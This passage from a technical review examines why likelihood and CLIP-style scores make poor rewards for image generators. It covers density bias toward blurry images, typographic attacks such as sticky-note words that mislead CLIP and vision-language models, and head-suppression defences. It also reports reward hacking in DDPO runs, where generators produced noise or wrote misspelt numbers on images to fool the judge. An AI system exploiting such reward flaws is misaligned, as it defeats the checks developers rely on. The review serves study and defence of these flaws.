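Converting images to a different pixel encoding lowers their probability density where it spreads them apart and raises it where it squeezes them together. If a pixel's brightness $x$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and is stored as $y = x^2$, the density of $y$ is $1/(2x)$. A pixel of brightness 0.1 then has nine times the density of one of brightness 0.9, although their densities were equal before. Over 3,072 such independent pixels, the log-density of a picture with brightness 0.1 throughout rises by 6,750 nats relative to one with brightness 0.9 throughout, even though the conversion changes neither the pictures nor how often each occurs.

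Le Lan and Dinh prove that this freedom is almost total. For any continuous score that stays above some positive number, there is a reversible change of format that makes the density equal to that score. For any two images, another such change swaps their densities and leaves the overall distribution unchanged. The theorems cover only continuous data, so they don't apply directly to an autoregressive model's token probabilities, although the choice of tokens is similarly arbitrary. Nobody would use the formats in these proofs in practice, but latent diffusion models, which generate a compressed code and then decode it into pixels, do work in coordinates learned by another network. A density over those codes can rank pictures differently from a density over pixels, for reasons unrelated to how the pictures look.

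Ratios of densities don't depend on the image format because the conversion factor cancels. The ideal CLIP score is the logarithm of such a ratio, $p(x \mid c)/p(x)$. The output log-likelihood, $\log p(x \mid c)$, is this score plus $\log p(x)$, which does depend on the format.

A separate argument concerns which model to use as the judge. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, take an excellent image model $p$ and a useless one $q$ that emits noise, and mix them so that 99% of the output is noise. For every image,

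$$\log[0.01\,p(x) + 0.99\,q(x)] \ge \log p(x) - \log 100,$$

so the mixture loses at most 4.61 nats of log-likelihood. On images of 32 by 32 pixels, different models can be thousands of nats apart. A model that produces garbage 99 times out of 100 could still sit near the top of a likelihood ranking. The reverse also happens: a lookup table of training images produces convincing pictures and gets a terrible likelihood on new ones. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) reports a milder version of the mismatch, in which models with better likelihoods often have slightly worse FID, a common measure of how closely a set of generated images resembles real ones.

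So a good score on a likelihood benchmark is a weak reason to trust a model to judge images. However, the mixture argument does not show that such a model would reward noise. The mixture would still rank a photograph above any single noise image, because noise spreads over an enormous volume and each noise image therefore has a low density. Theis and colleagues themselves note that the mixture might work very well for classifying images or filling in missing pixels.

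### What the highest-density images look like

Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, built a sampler to find these images. A common type of diffusion sampler adds back a little fresh randomness at every denoising step, so one half-finished picture can lead to many different final ones. The team derived an equation that exactly tracks the most probable of those final pictures under certain conditions, but every step would take at least 6,000 times as much computation as a normal one for images of 32 by 32 pixels, and roughly 400,000 times as much at 256 by 256.

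Their practical version uses a simpler equation, which would be correct if the data were Gaussian. It runs an ordinary sampler down to a chosen noise level, then continues with the full denoising step but adds no fresh randomness. With real images, it is not guaranteed to reach the most probable picture, but its outputs have far higher likelihoods than ordinary samples. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the team compared the method's output with 512 ordinary continuations at each of several noise levels, and none of the continuations had a higher likelihood.

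The table gives the average negative log-likelihood in bits per dimension, so lower numbers mean more probable images. Numbers below zero are possible because a density, unlike a probability, can exceed one.

| Training images | Ordinary samples | High-density samples, best setting |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 4.44 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 3.16 | −2.74 |
| Faces, 256 × 256 | 1.01 | −4.01 |
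| Churches, 256 × 256 | 0.77 | −1.15 |

For the faces, five bits in each of 196,608 dimensions comes to about 684,000 nats.

The final image depends on when the randomness stops. If it stops while the image is still mostly noise, the result is blank. If it stops at a moderate noise level, the result looks like a cartoon drawing, and at a low level it looks like a blurred photograph. In the higher-resolution models, the blurry images had the highest likelihoods, but the cartoons also had higher likelihoods than ordinary samples, even though the training sets contained no cartoons.

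Stable Diffusion 2.1, a latent diffusion model, also produced cartoon-like and blurry pictures, even though every prompt began with "A photo of". So neither generating in a compressed latent space nor prompting for a photo seems to prevent the effect. This evidence is weaker because Karczewski and colleagues show only example pictures for that model, not likelihoods.

Their simplest experiment needs no special sampler. They blurred photographs of faces at seven strengths, from no blur to very heavy, with 192 images at each strength. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blurring raised it more. Across all 1,344 images, the log-likelihood had a 97% correlation with how little information the image contained, measured by the size of its compressed PNG file.

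The 97% correlation probably overstates how closely likelihood tracks file size. Blurring an image both shrinks its file and raises its likelihood, so a set of images ranging from sharp to extremely blurred would show a high correlation even if the two measures agreed less well on untouched photographs. The finding that blurring raises likelihood is harder to dispute, and it means that using this model's likelihood as a reward would favor blurry images.

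Karczewski and colleagues explain the pattern by how many ways an image can vary locally. A plain wall can vary in far fewer ways than a crowd. This fits the calculation with markets and skies, where pictures that vary less occupy a smaller volume and have a higher density.

### Simple images from outside the training data

Researchers had met a version of this problem earlier in anomaly detection, where they hoped that images unlike the training data would have low likelihoods. In 2019 Nalisnick and colleagues reported that models trained on CIFAR-10 could give higher likelihoods to SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, than to new CIFAR-10 images. A year later Serrà and colleagues connected this to the complexity of the images and proposed a correction based on how well each one compresses.

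Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues (2022), in *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models*, found that a diffusion model's likelihood estimates disagreed with several other measures of density and with human judgement. They instead measured density in an image classifier's feature space, which amounts to choosing different coordinates. When they pushed the generator hard towards low density on that measure, the images became poor, so rewarding low density would be no safer than rewarding high density.

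The newest and broadest test is in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (Lu, Hao and Chen, 2026), which ranks the CIFAR-10 test images by density under several kinds of network and compares the rankings with the images' compressed JPEG sizes. A score of 1 means that ranking the images by density gives the same order as ranking them by how well they compress, and 0 means no relationship. PixelCNN++, an autoregressive model, scored 0.90, a diffusion model scored 0.76, and iGPT, which works like a language model but on pixels, scored 0.73. These are unaltered photographs, so they give a fairer idea of the relationship than a set full of blurred ones. The diffusion model was the one Guth and colleagues had released, so the diffusion result is not independent of their paper.

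Lu and colleagues then retrained three of the models on only the 10% of training images with the lowest density, which are the most complicated ones. These models still ranked simple images highest, and their rankings correlated between 0.80 and 1.00 with the originals. Lu and colleagues also trained models on a single complicated image. The correlation with the original ranking was still at least 0.84 for Glow, which has an exact likelihood, and at least 0.94 for iGPT. It fell to 0.13 only for PixelCNN++, apparently because that model had fitted the colours and textures of its one image.

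The argument about volume cannot fully explain this, because it describes a perfect model of a collection that includes some plain pictures, and these models had seen none or almost none. Some of the preference must come from the networks and how they learn. The preference isn't always present before training, since untrained versions of iGPT and PixelCNN++ ranked images in an order almost unrelated to that of the trained versions. Training a likelihood reward model on detailed photographs may therefore not stop it from giving its highest scores to plain images.

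The one apparent exception was DINOv2, an image-recognition network from which Lu and colleagues calculated a kind of density. Its ranking showed little agreement with those of the generative models on CIFAR-10, but it agreed with them on larger ImageNet photographs. The team suspects that enlarging CIFAR-10's tiny pictures to DINOv2's input size had disrupted the ranking.

They also tried a compression-based correction modelled on that of Serrà and colleagues. The corrected Glow scores still had a correlation of 0.98 with PixelCNN++ and 0.96 with JPEG simplicity. This suggests that subtracting a measure of simplicity from an output likelihood reward, at least in the obvious way, could change the scores without removing the bias.

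In another of their experiments, adding a tiny amount of random noise to the SVHN house numbers lowered their likelihoods under Glow from above those of CIFAR-10 to below them. The noise changed the images' pixel variance by less than 0.1% and did not change what they depict. Nalisnick and colleagues had earlier attributed the high likelihoods to SVHN's lower variance, but this experiment shows that variance cannot be the whole cause.

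Glow's likelihood, like that of a flow-matching model, combines the density of the noise behind an image with a term for how much the network stretches space. The ranking of images by total likelihood had a correlation of 0.9975 with the ranking by the stretching term alone, and 0.588 with the ranking by noise density. This is as expected from the Gaussian example, because the noise behind nearly every image lies in the same thin shell. Its density therefore varies little between images, and almost all the differences in likelihood come from the stretching term.

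Text has a similar problem. Lu and colleagues describe high-likelihood strings that are repetitive or nearly meaningless. Sharpening did improve mathematics answers, but those answers were sampled from a language model that had been given a problem to solve, which rules out most such strings.

### Real photographs vary much more than Gaussian samples

The thin shell describes the noise well but photographs poorly. Guth and colleagues trained a network to output an image's log-density directly, and ran it on 50,000 test photographs from ImageNet, in greyscale at 64 by 64 pixels. The log-densities covered a range of about 32,000 nats, which corresponds to a probability ratio of $10^{14,000}$. The curve they fitted to the results implies a standard deviation of around 3,800 nats, compared with 45 nats for samples from a standard Gaussian with the same number of dimensions.

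The photographs with the highest probability density showed small objects on blank, often white, backgrounds, and those with the lowest were full of fine texture. Higher contrast lowered the density, while brightness hardly affected it. Two networks trained on separate sets of 100,000 images gave nearly identical values, so the ranking depended little on which images were used for training.

This limits the typical-set argument, because it shows that a very high density doesn't by itself mean that an image is unnatural. A photograph of a cup on a white table can have a very high density and still be a good photograph. But the wide range of densities also makes density a worse reward. In the Gaussian example, picking the most probable of sixteen samples gains about 70 nats and moves the radius from 55.4 to 54.2, which nobody would notice. When images differ by thousands of nats, the same choice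 can pick the plainest of the sixteen.

The 2.3 nats that a picture gained earlier by fitting its prompt ten times better would be unlikely to affect the result. Guth and colleagues estimate that their two networks disagree by about 0.1 decibels per dimension, or 94 nats per image. Pictures made for the same prompt should differ less in likelihood than random ImageNet photographs do, but the differences would have to be very small for 2.3 nats to matter.

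*Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2025) used a diffusion model to generate 12,000 ImageNet-style images and kept the 10,000 with the highest likelihoods. Even this mild use of likelihood as a reward favored simple images with clean backgrounds, which ranked highest. These images were not necessarily better, and the quality measures were consistent with this.

*Shaping Useful Noise* (2026) uses likelihoods in a more promising way. It compares the mean and spread of log-densities in sets of synthetic images with those of real photographs, so a set can score badly for being too probable or too improbable. This works for judging a whole dataset, but it would be easier to exploit as a reward for a single image, because a blank image with the right amount of grain could have the same log-density as an ordinary photograph.

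### Whether a policy would get there

These measurements show which images score highly, but not which images a generator would find if it were trained on the score. Karczewski and colleagues needed a special sampler because ordinary sampling never returns these high-scoring images in practice. Policy-gradient training can only reinforce images that the policy already makes, so it would have to reach the blank and cartoon-like ones through a series of small improvements in score.

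The blur experiment suggests that such a route exists. Any photograph can be made slightly blurrier, and in that test more blur always raised the likelihood. Guth and colleagues tried a more direct method on ten images, adjusting their pixels for 1,000 steps, each in the direction that raised the log-density fastest. This raised the log-density of five images by up to about 7,700 nats and generally made them smoother, with some visual artefacts. For the other five, which were already the most probable, the calculation was too unstable to find any increase. Measured in decibels per dimension, the highest log-density among the five altered images that improved was less than half that of the most probable image in the set.

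Likelihood may be easier to raise by training a generator than by optimizing a single image. All of a generator's images come from the same weights, so one small change towards less detail could raise the score for every prompt at once. Only training runs that use output likelihood as the reward can show whether this happens.

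## Tests on fixed images: written words and other shortcut features

Finding a fault in a reward by training a generator takes far more resources than testing the reward on fixed images. For such a test, researchers gather images that might expose a particular weakness, score them, and compare the scores with what people see. They have tested CLIP this way since 2021, and later did the same with preference models, vision-language models and classifiers built from image generators. Many of the faults they have found involve shortcut features, which occur alongside the right answer in the training data but are not what the score is meant to measure.

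### How a shortcut forms

Suppose a network is learning to tell cows from camels, and 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. Colour is easier to learn than an animal's shape, so the network learns the background first. Training raises the log-probability of the right answer, and each image raises the score for that answer with a strength of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the network already gives it. This strength starts at 0.5 for every image. Once the network gives "cow" a probability of 0.95 whenever it detects grass, the strength for a cow on grass is only 0.05, so the image teaches the network little about cows. The strength is still high for a cow on a beach, but such images are rare, and a large network can memorise them one by one.

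*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) describes this sequence and measures it in a network that sorts online comments. The training signal from ordinary examples quickly vanished, while the signal from the exceptions started high and then also faded.

CLIP's training allows a similar shortcut. Web captions often repeat words visible in the picture, so CLIP can match many book covers to their captions by reading the titles. This is fine during training, where the task is only to find the right caption, but relying on the text becomes a mistake when a developer uses the score to judge what a picture depicts.

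### A word on a sticky note

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) reported that writing a word on a picture could make CLIP classify the picture by that word. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh et al., 2025) gives the example of a photograph with "tiger" written across it, which CLIP can then label a tiger.

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest set of real photographs for measuring this. Nine people photographed objects, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, producing 1,162 images that cover 660 kinds of object and 206 different words or phrases. For comparison, the team made two copies of each image, one with the writing covered up and one with the same word printed digitally on the note. A CLIP-type model passes if the image's vector is closer to the vector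 for the object's name than to the vector for the written word, so guessing would score 50%.

Across 99 such models, the handwritten words lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average, and the printed ones by 36. The drop varied widely between models. The table also includes some large vision-language models, which chose between the same two labels in a multiple-choice question.

| Model | Accuracy with the word covered (%) | Accuracy with the handwritten word (%) |
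|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 99.1 | 40.1 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, trained on LAION-2B | 98.7 | 69.2 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 99.2 | 81.4 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5 | 58.4 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0 | 84.9 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 99.1 | 52.0 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 97.4 | 81.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 |

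OpenAI's original model chose the word over the object about 60% of the time. Among the CLIP-type models, size made no noticeable difference, but the training data did. One design, ViT-B/16, scored 88.7% after training on a large unfiltered web collection and 71.2% after training on the part of that collection that OpenAI's CLIP scored highly. This supports the earlier suspicion that filtering by CLIP score, as LAION's makers did, passes on a preference for visible text. Some of the gap may arise because a model trained on unfiltered data is worse at everything, including reading.

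The benchmark doesn't fully test rewards, because it compares two labels for the same image, whereas a reward compares several images for the same prompt. If a clock with "taxi" written beside it scores higher for "taxi" than for "clock", the lettering has raised the "taxi" score, but the image might still score lower than a good photograph of a taxi. Even so, if a generator cannot yet draw what the prompt asks for, adding letters may be the easiest way to raise its reward, as when Black and colleagues' generator wrote "sixx ttutttas" on a picture of turtles.

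### Large vision-language models

Prompt likelihood and answer-token probability come from vision-language models, many of which inherit the weakness. All the LLaVA models in the benchmark use the same OpenAI vision encoder, which by itself scored only 33.9% on the handwritten words. With a small language model attached, accuracy was between 40% and 58%, and with the largest it was 85%, so the language model can evidently correct many of the encoder's errors. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024) had found the same weakness in four older open models, although the more capable ones were less easily distracted.

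Larger models do not always score higher, though. Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion parameters, scored 71.0%, well below the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA. Westerhoff and colleagues also gave one model an encoder that had done better on their benchmark, keeping its language model and training the same. Robustness did not clearly improve, and overall performance fell.

GPT-4o lost less than three points, and newer models may well do better on sticky notes. But recent models still read text in images differently from people. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent closed models on 300 images in which one text, drawn in sharp outline, lay over another in soft shading. People could read both. At full resolution, most of the models read the outlined text nearly as well as people did but almost never read all of the shaded text. Shrinking the images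 to 64 by 64 pixels let the models read the shaded text well but made the outlined text illegible to everyone. A reward built on such a model could miss lettering that any user would notice.

The multiple-choice format is close to answer-token probability, since both depend on a single answer to a direct question. Multiple-choice results are weaker evidence about prompt likelihood, where the model has to predict a whole sentence. One word written in a picture could help the model predict one word of the prompt, but most of the prompt would have to be written there to help with every token. However, a direct question at least tells the model to judge what the picture depicts. A request for a description also allows the model to describe the writing, and a good description of a sign normally quotes it.

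### The attention heads that read

Two groups have traced how written words get into CLIP's image vector. The encoder turns square patches of the picture into tokens and adds a class token, whose final state becomes the image vector. At each layer, attention heads move information between tokens by taking weighted averages over them. Each head's weights show where its information comes from.

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) placed words over ordinary photographs and trained a simple classifier at each layer to name the word from the class token alone. Its accuracy was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the second half of the network, and exceeded 99% at the last layer of every model they tried. A similar classifier for the depicted object improved gradually throughout. The encoder therefore seems to build up information about the object bit by bit but add information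 about the written word rather suddenly.

To find the heads responsible, the team measured how much of each head's attention to the patches fell on those containing text. In the smallest model, most heads had no bias toward text, but a few in the second half of the layers scored more than two standard deviations above the mean, and the classifier for words began to succeed only after those layers. The team then moved these heads' attention from the patches to the class token. The more they moved, the less the written word affected the answer, which is good evidence that these heads cause the effect.

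Dyslexify, the resulting defence, switches off the contribution of such heads to the class token. It goes through them from the highest score down, skips any that don't help, and stops before accuracy on ordinary images falls by a full percentage point. In five OpenCLIP models (open versions of CLIP), it switched off at most a tenth of the heads. Accuracy rose by up to 22 points on a set of ImageNet photographs with added words, and by up to 31 points on another set. On ordinary images, accuracy nearly always stayed within one point of the original, and the largest loss was 1.74 points, in recognising types of aircraft.

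Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, found the heads differently, by testing how strongly text patches drive random directions in each head's output. This takes under a minute and uses 1,280 images. On RTA-100, a standard set of 1,000 images with misleading words, average accuracy over five CLIP models rose from 55.1% to 71.7%, compared with 67.0% for Dyslexify with the same small amount of data. Accuracy on ordinary images again fell by less than one point. For ViT-H/14, the share of images that the model labelled with the written word fell from 42.0% to 14.4%. That is a large improvement, but a generator searching for exploitable images could still use about one in seven of these.

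In November 2026 the same group published a further version, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, whose method first breaks each head's output into separate features. Its largest gain was 46.9 points, for ViT-H/14 on a small set of photographs with sticky notes. One variant lowered the largest model's accuracy on ordinary images by 3.3 points. The team reduced this loss to 0.4 points by suppressing a head only when its output was unusually strong for the image, but this made the gains slightly smaller. A control experiment supports the choice of heads. The team switched off the same number of heads at random, twenty times per model. The average change in accuracy on ImageNet images with added words ranged from −5.1 to +7.9 points, compared with gains of 12.8 to 23.3 points for the chosen heads.

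Scrambled letter shapes and real words produced nearly the same ranking of heads in one model and similar rankings in another, so the heads apparently respond more to how writing looks than to what it means. Suppressing them should therefore also reduce the effect of misspelt lettering, which image generators tend to produce. The November paper does not settle whether suppression would work on lettering that looks unlike ordinary print. Training could push a generator towards such lettering if no other writing still raised the score.

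None of this has helped large vision-language models much. In the July paper, Liu, Ye and colleagues applied their method to seven versions of Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3, and tested them on multiple-choice questions about images with misleading words. Average accuracy rose by 0.01 to 1.73 points. The abstract describes these gains as substantial, but the November paper is more cautious. In Gemma 3, switching off random heads worked about as well as switching off the chosen ones on the two easier sets of questions. Switching off the chosen heads did better only on the hardest set, by 28 answers out of 3,166. In InternVL3.5, suppressing heads made practically no difference.

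A probable reason is that CLIP represents the whole image with one token, while these models usually pass all the patches to the language model, so written words can influence the answer through many patches. A developer who replaced a CLIP score with prompt likelihood would usually get a model that resists written words better, but would lose the best-tested method for making a model ignore them.

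### Why a reward cannot simply stop reading

Users often ask for text in a picture, such as a shop sign that says "OPEN" or a birthday cake with a name on it. A reward that ignores letters cannot be used to check whether that text is correct. Hufe and colleagues accept this limitation and recommend their models for uses where the danger from misleading text outweighs the value of reading. The November paper also acknowledges the trade-off but does not measure how much reading ability its method removes. The small losses on ordinary images don't show this, because those tests cover only object recognition.

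It would be better to decide case by case whether a reward should ignore written words. *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023) leaves the image encoder unchanged and adds a learned token before each object's name in the text input. This raised accuracy by 17.7 points on real photographs with misleading words and lowered it by 0.64 points on ordinary ones. A reward could use the token for most prompts and drop it for prompts that ask for lettering. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) presents an encoder that can be instructed in writing to attend to or ignore text in an image. Misleading words had cut the accuracy of ordinary encoders on ImageNet to 48.3%, and the instruction to ignore them made the new encoder more robust.

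Even so, such a switch cannot help with a prompt that needs both abilities. For "a baker under a sign that says OPEN", the reward should give credit for the word "OPEN" on the sign but none for the word "baker" written anywhere in the picture. A single setting for the whole image cannot do this, because the reward has to depend on which words belong where.

Judging lettering also requires recognising its style. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 vision-language models on text in 26 fonts and four scripts. The models read the text and named its colour almost perfectly, but all of them were poor at recognising the font's style. Larger models were not reliably better, while a little extra training on synthetic examples helped a lot, so the original training data probably covered font styles poorly. Until that changes, if a prompt asks for "OPEN" in flowing italics,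 a reward based on these models will give the generator a strong incentive to spell the word correctly but hardly any to slant it.

### When more detail lowers the score

Written words are the best-measured shortcut in CLIP, but it uses others too. Joseph and colleagues broke one CLIP model's internal activity into thousands of features and suppressed those connected with a known shortcut. Suppressing "blond" features made the model better at telling men from women in celebrity portraits, and suppressing features for land and water made it better at recognising birds in unusual surroundings. The model had evidently been using hair colour to judge sex and scenery to identify birds, though neither determines the answer.

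Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, describe a fault that bears more directly on rewards, which is that CLIP often fails to score richer images higher. They took pairs of images for the same prompt from Pick-a-Pic, the collection behind PickScore, and added a third. For this image, a language model added detail to the prompt and a newer generator drew the result. They scored all three against the original short prompt. CLIP scored the richer image above the better of the original two only 52.8% of the time, barely more than chance. In another test, which used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo throughout, expanding the prompts lowered the average CLIP score from 0.340 to 0.326, while the aesthetic predictor's score rose from 6.56 to 6.78.

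Their explanation treats the CLIP score as roughly the information that image and text share, divided by the square root of the text's information times the image's:

$$\text{CLIP}(v,t) \approx \frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,I(v)}}.$$

Suppose the prompt contains 10 units of information, and a plain picture contains 16 and shares 8 of them with the prompt. Its score is $8/\sqrt{160}$, or 0.63. A richer picture with 36 units, 9 of them shared, scores $9/\sqrt{360}$, or 0.47, although it shows more of what the prompt asked for.

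The formula is a rule of thumb, and the team assumed that the third image was better because it came from a refined prompt, without having anyone judge it. Someone who asks for "a cat" may not want a cathedral behind it, in which case a lower faithfulness score is correct. The team's own scoring model, trained on such triplets, picked the third image 100% of the time but agreed with users on ordinary pairs only 64.7% of the time, less often than PickScore. It may have learned mainly to recognise the newer generator's style.

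The paper's numbers also only partly support its broader claim that preference models share the flaw. ImageReward chose the richer image 58% of the time, but HPSv2 did so 72% of the time and PickScore 75%, at least as often as they agree with users on ordinary pairs. In the test with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, their scores hardly changed. Training on human choices seems to have removed most, but not all, of CLIP's bias against detail.

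When Ba and colleagues trained that generator directly on the CLIP score, its result on GenEval, a benchmark of objects, counts, colours and positions, fell from 0.69 to 0.13. Training on their replacement score, which stops rewarding an image once it matches the prompt well enough, raised the result slightly, from 0.69 to 0.71. In a study with ten annotators and 300 prompts, people preferred images from the generator trained on the replacement score to those from the untrained generator 56% of the time, and 71% of the time with a second score trained only on image quality.

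Prompt likelihood could similarly penalize detail in an image, because a caption becomes less probable when others become more probable, as with the dogs and the poodle. A picture of a cat on a rainy windowsill at dusk makes longer captions more likely and the short caption "a cat" less likely. The size of this effect depends on whether the calculation includes the token that marks the end of the text. Without that token, the probability of "a cat" includes every caption that begins that way, such as "a cat on a rainy windowsill". With it, the model also has to predict that the caption stops there, which extra detail in the picture makes less likely. Long, detailed prompts should be penalized less, because they leave less of the picture unmentioned.

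Vision-language scores also have a shortcut on the text side. The model predicts some of the prompt's words from the others, so it depends less on the image. Lin, Chen and colleagues showed this by replacing pictures with noise.

### Classifiers built from image generators

There is substantial evidence that generative models rely less on shortcuts. It comes from turning them into classifiers. Instead of learning the probability of a label given an image, $p(y \mid x)$, a generative classifier learns the probability of the image given each label, $p(x \mid y)$, and picks

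$$\hat y = \arg\max_y\; p(x \mid y)\,p(y).$$

To classify an image with a diffusion model, researchers add noise to the image many times, use the network to remove the noise under each label, and choose the label that gives the smallest error.

Li and colleagues compared such classifiers with ordinary ones on five benchmarks in which a shortcut works for most of the training data but fails in testing. In Waterbirds, for example, most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. On the fairest measure, accuracy on the worst group (such as water birds on land), the ordinary classifier scored 32.2% and the diffusion classifier 79.4%. On Camelyon, a set of tissue slides, the diffusion classifier was 90.8% accurate at a hospital absent from the training data, and the ordinary classifier 78.3%.

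The generative approach scored highest on all five benchmarks, even against methods designed to remove shortcuts, though it beat the best of those by only half a point on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. On familiar data, however, it was better on three benchmarks and worse on two, scoring 79.8% against 90.6% on the online comments.

The team's explanation is that a network trained to predict every pixel has to keep learning after it has found the background, because it still has to predict the bird. They also tested two other explanations. Larger ordinary classifiers did no better on Waterbirds. On the comments, a network that learned to predict the text and then the label had a worst-group accuracy of 35.4%, compared with 35.7% for one that learned to predict only the label. The same kind of network reached 61.4% when it learned to predict the text from the label.

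A vision-language model generates text, but when its likelihoods are used to reward images, it belongs with ordinary classifiers. It is trained to predict words from an image, which does not require it to model the whole image. Prompt likelihood is $p(c \mid x)$, so the good results for $p(x \mid y)$ do not apply to it. Predicting a full caption requires more than predicting one label, which may reduce reliance on shortcuts, but the experiment gives no direct evidence for this.

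Generative classifiers do not always ignore shortcuts, either. In a simplified version of the problem, with one reliable feature, one shortcut that was right 90% of the time and about a thousand noise features, a simple generative classifier gave the shortcut almost no weight after only 16 examples. But when the reliable feature was four times as noisy, the generative classifier did worse than an ordinary one on both familiar and unfamiliar data. It gives the most weight to whichever feature is most consistent. On book covers, the printed title may well be the most consistent clue to the caption.

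Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, tested three text-to-image models, with no further training, on pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, such as a dog with the surface of a clock. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape was 96% for people, 99% for Imagen, 93% for Stable Diffusion and 92% for Parti. For CLIP, it was 80% with one wording of the labels and 57% with an average over 80 wordings. For ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, it was 21%.

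On 17 sets of distorted or unusual images, the results were less one-sided. Imagen was 71% accurate overall and Stable Diffusion 69%, both close to human accuracy. But CLIP with 80 wordings also reached 71%, and a very large ordinary classifier reached 80%. All three generators did much worse than people on rotated images, and Imagen also did poorly on images that kept only fine detail.

Some of the preference for shape may come from the noise rather than from generative modelling itself. Adding noise to an image destroys fine texture first, so a network that removes noise has to rely on broad outlines. When Jaini and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on images with this kind of noise, its preference for shape rose from 21% to 57%, and to 78% when they also added noise during the test. Neglecting texture is mostly an advantage for a classifier, but if a reward neglected it, a generator could produce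 unnatural skin or fur with little loss of reward.

### What changes when images are optimised

Generative classifiers and likelihood rewards both use $\log p(x \mid c)$, but a classifier compares labels for one image, while a reward compares images for one prompt. Suppose a sharp photograph of two cats has a log-likelihood of −5,000 under "two cats" and −5,010 under "five cats", and a blurred copy has −3,000 and −3,001. The classifier labels both images correctly and is more certain about the sharp one. Used as an output likelihood reward for the prompt "two cats", the same model would score the blurred copy 2,000 nats higher. The overall probability of the image doesn't affect the classifier, because it is the same for every label and cancels.

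A reward could keep the classifier's advantage by using the difference in log-likelihood between the two prompts, which is 10 nats for the sharp photograph and 1 for the blurred copy. It would need to compare the correct prompt with either a list of wrong prompts or no prompt. The result would be closer to the ideal CLIP score than to output likelihood.

It is uncertain whether even this difference would survive optimisation. The most relevant evidence is in *Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024), which used Stable Diffusion as a classifier and tested it against adversarial attacks. In these attacks, an algorithm uses the model's gradients to alter an image until the model's answer changes. The classifier resisted standard attacks and AutoAttack, a widely used combination of strong attacks, without any special training. A version fine-tuned on the correct labels set a new record on CIFAR-10.

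These attacks are a harsher test than the sticky-note photographs because they search for the model's weak points. But they conventionally allow only tiny changes to a real photograph, so every image they try still looks like one, whereas a generator in training can change the whole picture. A diffusion classifier also estimates its likelihoods from random noise, which makes its gradients unreliable, so an attack may miss a weakness that exists. Policy-gradient training doesn't use the reward's gradients, so this would not hold it back in the same way.

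The generator is also more likely to encounter a rare fault because it produces far more images than the benchmark contains. A modest training run with 32 prompts per step, 16 images per prompt and 1,000 steps scores 512,000 images, over 400 times the number of photographs in the sticky-note benchmark. The run also concentrates on whatever scored well in earlier steps. A fault that affects one image in ten thousand would probably never appear in the benchmark, but the generator would encounter it about fifty times, even if training did not make it more common.

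## Training runs: image generators rewarded by CLIP-like scores and aesthetic predictors

A reward's weakness on fixed images matters for training only if a generator learns to exploit it. Since 2023, many groups have trained image generators on CLIP-like scores, aesthetic predictors and related rewards, and described what went wrong. A few of these rewards are close to a likelihood reward.

### Rewards for file size, beauty and matching descriptions

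Black and colleagues developed DDPO, an influential early method for training diffusion models by policy gradient. It treats the denoising steps, 50 of them in their experiments, as a series of decisions. At each step the generator has the prompt $c$ and a noisy image $x_t$, and its action is to produce a slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$. It draws that image from a Gaussian with a mean that the network predicts and a fixed spread, so the log-probability of the action is easy to calculate. The reward $r$ arrives only when the image is finished, and it counts for every step:

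$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[r(x_0,c)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\Big].$$

The formula doesn't need the gradient of the reward, so any number will do, even the size of a file.

"Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning" describes training Stable Diffusion 1.4 on four rewards. Two were based on the image's JPEG file size, with compressibility favouring small files and incompressibility favouring large ones. The third was the LAION aesthetic predictor. For the fourth, the vision-language model LLaVA described the image, and a sentence-similarity measure compared the description with the prompt.

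When rewarded by the aesthetic predictor, the generator switched from natural-looking photographs of animals to artistic drawings. The training prompts named only 45 animals, but the same change appeared with other animals and, to some extent, with everyday objects. With LLaVA's descriptions as the reward, the generator learned to draw scenes it had never managed before, such as a dolphin riding a bike. Nearly all of these pictures also became more like cartoons. Black and colleagues suggest that such scenes may have appeared mostly as cartoons in the original training data, or that LLaVA may recognise simple cartoons more easily.

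Two runs failed because the generator raised its score without producing the images the team wanted. In one, the team rewarded incompressibility, and after enough training the generator produced only noise. The score was correct, since noise is hard to compress. In the other, prompts asked for a certain number of animals, and the generator wrote the number on the image instead of learning to count. It put "sixx ttutttas" above a picture of eight turtles, and LLaVA treated the text as the number of animals.

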